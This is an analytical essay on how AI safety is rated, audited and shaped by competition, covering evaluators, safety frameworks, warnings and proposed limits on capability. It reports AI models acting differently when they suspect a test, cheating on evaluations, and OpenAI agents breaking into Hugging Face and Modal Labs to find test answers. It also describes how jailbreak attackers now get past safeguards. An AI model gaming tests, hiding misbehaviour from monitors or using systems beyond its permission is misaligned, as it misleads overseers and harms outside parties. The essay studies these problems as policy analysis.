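If the model suspects a test only 10% of the time in real work, it will cheat in about 18% of tasks there. The rating would then be too low by a factor of six, and a firm that made its model better at spotting tests would improve its score without making the model any safer.

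A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but testers can't easily tell whether it does. They can make tests more realistic, though a more capable model is also likely to be better at noticing what is artificial about them.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

If public scores are unreliable, an outside expert with access to confidential material may assess safety better. Anthropic has tried this repeatedly with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misbehavior, and Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage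 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". METR published its review of that part of the report on October 20.

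METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, its successor may not be safe. This matters when comparing companies, because the model's developer could do much less safety work than a competitor whose model has that ability and still earn the same verdict.

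Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers can't see those examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment of how serious they are. But without the review, they would have had only Anthropic's more favorable account.

People disagree about how far to trust evaluators. Two days after METR's review, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, for its members' financial and personal ties to the industry and to each other. For instance, one of METR's board members had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another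 evaluator.

Transluce discloses some of these ties. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and donations from OpenAI employees 6%, all without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the forum's standard on conflicts of interest doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope that the company will invite it back. METR's October review is some evidence that evaluators don't always do this, since one that only wanted another invitation probably wouldn't have written it. But Anthropic could have chosen not to invite METR at all.

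### The audits under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will make outside checking more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026 without setting any dates, then agreed on December 3 to the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House statement for these deadlines.

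| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is complying |

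The plan for safety controls is the only item the companies have promised to announce. It will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Stan adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

A confidential audit can still be useful. A board that reads a bad report may delay a release, and a written warning could later count against the company in court. But buyers can't use confidential audits to compare companies, and each company hires its own auditor, who may be lenient to keep the client. The insurers who pay for IIHS's crash tests don't have that incentive.

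The government's own tests are even harder to learn about. A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The White House finished the framework by August but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

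Developers could train their models on published test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret. But Gray Swan still publishes its methods and every score, and officials could do the same.

### How AI compares with cars

The features that made crash ratings work are mostly weaker or missing in AI.

| Feature | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer benefits from safety | The buyer usually rides in the car | Often true of everyday faults, but not of misuse |
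| Testers don't need the makers' money | The government and insurers pay | Companies hire their own auditors, and their staff fund some evaluators |
| Every product faces the same test | All cars hit the same barrier | True of Gray Swan's tests, but companies write their own risk reports |
| The product can't recognize the test | True of crash tests | Models often suspect a test |
| Buyers can see the results | The government's ratings are on every new car | Some scores are public, but audits may stay confidential |
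| Researchers can compare ratings with real harm | Tens of thousands of people die on US roads each year | Possible for common faults, but not for catastrophes |
| Testers have time to correct mistakes | They had years | Developers replace models within weeks or months |
| The law sets a minimum | Federal standards apply to every new car | Most safeguards are voluntary |

The comparison with real harm may be the most important of these, because without it nobody can show that a better score means fewer people hurt. Such a comparison has at least begun for cheating by agents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were looking for the answers to a test, which is the behavior Gray Swan measures. InternetUA also cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A low cheating score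 may therefore predict good conduct more generally, but one incident and one line of research are much weaker evidence than decades of death records.

Evidence from real use is harder to collect for AI models because they are replaced so quickly. IIHS could wait for thousands of real crashes involving the cars it had rated. By contrast, Gray Swan's tracker lists three Gemini 4 models dated within nine days of each other in November 2026. By the time researchers know how often a model causes trouble in use, many of its customers will have switched to a newer one.

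### Whether changing the tests is enough

Crash ratings also had serious faults, which led to the redesigns that strengthened only the driver's side. The ratings still made cars safer because the testers noticed the faults and changed the tests. Supporters of AI ratings can argue that the same will happen with AI, and that developers who chase a flawed score will still fix real problems. Kolter told TechCrunch he hoped the tracker would lead AI companies to compete on safety as well as capability.

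Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the best evidence that developers respond to ratings. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 on the same 100 indicators, and much of the gain came from facts that companies first disclosed while the researchers were preparing the second edition. The researchers then made some of the questions harder and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and in 2025 the average fell to about 40. Part of that fall came from these changes, so it doesn't measure how much less open the original companies had become. But the earlier rise shows that companies will publish more when someone counts what they publish. They might respond more slowly to a rating of the model itself, because disclosure takes much less work than making a model safer.

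There is little sign in the AI Safety Index that companies competed for better grades. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, though the reviewers may have become stricter. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

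One advantage AI testers have over IIHS is that they can change a test in days. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who got past models' safeguards. In a competition that ended on November 27, 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron. Kolter said attackers used to succeed by telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but they now write long passages that the model gradually comes to treat as part of its task. Because attackers keep learning, a developer can't prepare for such a test by defending only against last year's attacks.

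This approach suits faults that an attacker can provoke and everyone can then see, such as a model that explains how to make a poison. It is much less useful for catching a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because a new test can also show those signs. To find that fault, someone has to compare the model's test results with records of its behavior in real use. Developers hold those records, so an auditor with the right to demand them could learn more than anyone could from a public rating.

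## Whether rivals copy safeguards or shortcuts, and who guards against harm to outsiders

An auditor who can demand a developer's records also needs a standard to judge them by, and the nearest thing to one is the developer's own safety framework. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, when no law required it, and by February 2025 most of its large American rivals had one too. Governments and employees were also pushing for frameworks during that time, so their spread may not have been a race to the top.

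### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic defined levels of danger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, loosely modeling them on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

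| Company | First framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Britain had asked leading companies in the autumn to publish their safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit was about to open |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | The Seoul deadline had arrived |

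The dates suggest that governments prompted the latecomers to publish safety frameworks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit. If it had been losing many customers or researchers to companies with frameworks, it would have had a reason to publish much sooner.

OpenAI's framework is better evidence of rivalry, since OpenAI followed quickly without a deadline. But OpenAI was also responding to the British request, and the evaluator METR, which had helped develop the idea, was promoting it to the whole industry. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

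Dario Amodei argues that competition for staff helps spread responsible practices between AI companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He gives no figures, names no practice that spread this way, and has an obvious interest in the claim being believed. It is still plausible, because a company can ask a sought-after researcher why they went elsewhere, whereas it rarely learns why it lost one customer among millions.

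Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so having one no longer sets a company apart. Whether companies copy precautions that require sacrifice matters more. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face. The other reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. The framework therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow down.

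OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, which would add $20 million to every $100 million spent on computing. But Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

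Anthropic may have thought its own monitoring was good enough. But a month later, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. In Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s model, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, but OpenAI had announced only a temporary slowdown.

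### Clauses that depend on rivals

In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) promised to update its framework and to keep to "the highest standards of safety". Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the update, released in April 2025, added an exception allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so and that an adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

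Even a company that cares about outsiders could have a reason to use such a clause. Suppose a filter stops 100 attacks a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model without a filter, and the people behind 80 of those attacks switch to it. The filter now prevents only 20 attacks a year but still annoys as many legitimate customers. The company might protect more people by spending the money on something else.

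But if every company may relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk partly guards against this, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic wrote such an exception before OpenAI did. It noted in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. The three companies that had published the first frameworks therefore all added exceptions within roughly half a year.

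Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training, with narrow exceptions, if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. By the summer, Lawfare reports, Anthropic was offering to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and others could verify it.

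This is the most direct evidence in the frameworks that rivalry erodes safety commitments, because Anthropic gave rivalry as its reason. But a company might also blame its competitors when it drops a promise it found inconvenient. In either case, customers didn't value the promise enough to make Anthropic keep it.

In September 2026, OpenAI described its own duty more firmly when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the framework requires OpenAI to "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can evidently follow a strict rule in one case while reserving the right to relax its rules in others.

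### What Moonshot left out of its training data

To protect outsiders, the Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

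Moonshot had a technical reason to remove the knowledge instead of training the model to refuse. It published the model's weights on November 4, and people who run a model on their own machines can often strip out its refusals. They could also try to teach the model the missing material, but that takes more data and skill. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign buyers and governments that distrust Chinese models, or to avoid blame for a future attack.

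Ordinary customers are less likely to have asked for the change. Some security teams have reason to dislike it, because they use the same knowledge to find weaknesses in their own networks. The same model did poorly in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, and that weakness harms the people who use it. Moonshot had protected outsiders from one risk while leaving its own customers exposed to another, and a firm that considered only its marginal buyers would more likely have done the opposite.

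The sacrifice looks smaller next to the previous model, which scored 33%. The score would have risen by 57.5 points without the filtering, and it still rose by 48 with it. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase, and the public got a much more capable hacking tool than before. So a company that filters each new model can be more careful than its rivals while the danger to outsiders still grows.

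Moonshot didn't lose its position by filtering either. On December 3, the model led all open-weight models on a general index of capability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). This makes the filtering look like less of a sacrifice, but it should also make the precaution easier for competitors to copy. It is too early to tell whether they will.

### Harm that no customer bears

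The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also attacked Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the victims would have no contract with the developer.

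Victims first have to find out who harmed them. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supports a legal duty to notify organizations promptly when a developer's model breaks through their security and gains access to protected systems or data. Such a duty would make existing liability more effective. If courts make developers pay for 20% of the harm, but victims identify the developer in only half of all cases, developers pay for only 10% of the harm overall, and reliable notice would raise that to 20%.

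Other protections work outside the AI companies. For example, someone who wanted to release an engineered virus would usually need to obtain its genetic material first. A California bill that OpenAI endorsed would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of DNA-making machines, to follow federal screening standards. The DNA makers would bear most of the cost, so OpenAI's support for the bill doesn't show how much OpenAI would sacrifice to protect outsiders.

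OpenAI also endorsed bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills it now supports, and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. Its support for mandatory national rules is more significant, since these would restrict OpenAI directly. But they would restrict its competitors too, so OpenAI would lose less than if it took the same precautions alone.

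### How a warning can speed up a rival

Developers can also protect outsiders by warning them of a danger. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers learned that they had to fix flaws in their products quickly, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find those flaws. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models what competitors might do with that knowledge.

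In the model, a developer finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability, then decides whether to publish that proof as a warning. A rival decides whether to bring forward its next investment, such as a training run. The published warning proves the danger but contains no direct information about the developer's progress.

A developer's warning about dangerous capabilities gives its rival a reason to be careful, because rushing now looks more dangerous. But such capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so the rival also concludes that the developer is probably further ahead than it had thought. That makes speed more valuable if the rival can still catch up, but discourages the rival if the lead is too large to close.

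In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. Of the developers that find one, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the others. Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. Before hearing any news, the rival sees a 22% chance that the developer is advanced, so it can expect from speeding up

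10 × 22% − 3 − 3 × 20% = −1.4.

If it learned of the danger from an evaluation picked at random, it could expect

10 × 70% − 3 − 3 = +1.

The rival then has a reason to speed up even though it fully believes that the technology is dangerous.

However, developers choose whether to warn, and this affects what a rival can infer from a warning. An advanced developer loses more if its rival speeds up, so it warns less often than a less advanced one with the same evidence. The rival knows this and treats each warning as weaker evidence that the developer is advanced. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so few advanced developers would warn that speeding up would no longer benefit it. In the example, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings, unless the rewards for warning are high.

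Those rewards could be subsidies or good publicity. The table uses Ding's figures, in which a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points because defenders prepare, and a rival that speeds up raises it by four. The reward is in the same units as the payoffs above. The last column averages over all projects, most of which never issue a warning.

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that a warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
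|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate reward leads developers to share warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but a large one causes so much racing that the warnings do more harm than good.

Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model. The developer shares in the losses from an accident, so it issues a warning only if the protection outweighs the added risk from a faster race. But Ding notes that this guarantee can fail if a warning protects the developer's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

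Letting the developer also report to defenders without its rival's knowledge could help. In the example with a reward of 3.25, the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival then falls from 61% to 8%. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, partly because developers report more dangers.

There is no proof that the Mythos announcement had this effect. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed it as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity, but that program had been running since February. Ding writes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. Anthropic had also published the model's test results, so competitors didn't need to infer its progress from the warning.

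OpenAI reacts quickly to news of rivals' progress. It says it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A closer parallel is that it reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT after a rumor about Claude. Neither rumor was a safety warning, so these cases support only the part of the model in which companies speed up when they think they are behind.

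### The companies' calls for common limits

In a June 2026 report, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, "not private companies acting alone". A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, and that it would help build the systems for doing so (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Hugging Face incident brought the two positions closer. In July, Sam Altman said that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare, and many AI company employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". By September, according to Lehane, OpenAI was ready to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support", while pressing Congress for mandatory ones.

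Amodei's September essay took its title from the same phrase. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

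Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, so that others could trust the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, Amodei called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

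OpenAI published its own proposal on November 30. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

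They did suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

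Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, but before *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward it for completing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a limit on perplexity would therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning, and that they could also game the measure.

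Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, they would still make about six months of ordinary progress in a year under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of four to nine months. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the other ways of improving their models, like the carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side.

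The exchange is one of the better examples of a rival copying a safety measure. After OpenAI published its scores, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published its own figures, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". No regulator had set a deadline. But publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. And if Ding is right about how rivals react to signs of progress, a company that sees from the chart that it is behind may speed up.

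The proposals are also evidence about rivalry in general. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind, and says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If customers rewarded caution as strongly as Zuckerberg expects, a careful company would risk much less by pausing. The executives know their commercial incentives better than outsiders do, though they may exaggerate how much caution hurts their business.

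Altman, Brockman and Amodei do not want to end competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei still believes in the race to the top, and admits that it involves a conflict, because leading gives a careful company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field (Amodei).

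### Whether common rules would protect the leaders

Companies that ask for limits on their own industry may hope to gain from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had earned profits for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. He also questioned whether the industry should police itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece written before the September essay, warned of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself.

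Anthropic's lead can't explain why Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, since a slowdown might have left their companies behind Anthropic. But all three have an interest in keeping newcomers out, and safety rules can do that by imposing fixed costs. An audit bill of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the handful of well-funded developers with the most capable models, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt companies that aren't at the frontier. This solves most of the cost problem, but Lehane also expects other developers' models, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Outsiders lose protection if those developers stay exempt, but ending the exemption means a newcomer will face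 the full cost just as it becomes a serious competitor.

A limit on capability would affect competition differently from an audit. It would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up, so it is a poor way to preserve a technical lead. But it could help an established supplier keep its customers by preventing improvements that would give them reasons to switch. Anthropic, for example, overtook OpenAI among businesses after a powerful update to its programming tool.

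These objections matter most when the leading companies write the rules, choose the measure and decide who has passed. They apply less to rules that a legislature adopts after hearing from smaller developers, customers and the people at risk. A slowdown could still favor an incumbent by accident, and regulators would have to weigh that against the harm the slowdown prevents.

### The antitrust question

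Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on limits at all. In the United States, rivals generally can't agree to restrict what they sell. Two bakeries can each decide to close on Sundays, but they take a legal risk if they agree to do it. A coordinated pause would be an agreement to withhold better products, which is why a Lawfare article calls it the sharpest form of the problem. The article also argues that uncertainty about the law, justified or not, already discourages companies from working together on safety.

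Safety isn't a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Judges might be more sympathetic to a temporary pause over a catastrophic risk, but companies can't count on that.

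Companies have some room to act without an agreement. As Kaplan describes it, OpenAI's proposal would let developers individually adopt common limits, and a company that keeps to its own limit regardless of its rivals hasn't agreed to anything. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do the same is riskier, because it invites rivals to respond. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the difficulty, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The White House accord shows that the government is willing to bring the companies together, but its commitments don't limit how fast they may develop AI.

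Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law, but a broad exemption would be dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. Exhaust harms everyone, so a driver gains little from buying a cleaner car, and a carmaker that agreed to delay the equipment had few sales to lose. AI companies could similarly agree to hold back an expensive safeguard against misuse and call that an industry standard. To prevent this, an exemption could cover only agreements that a public authority has examined, and require the companies to show that each one makes outsiders safer.
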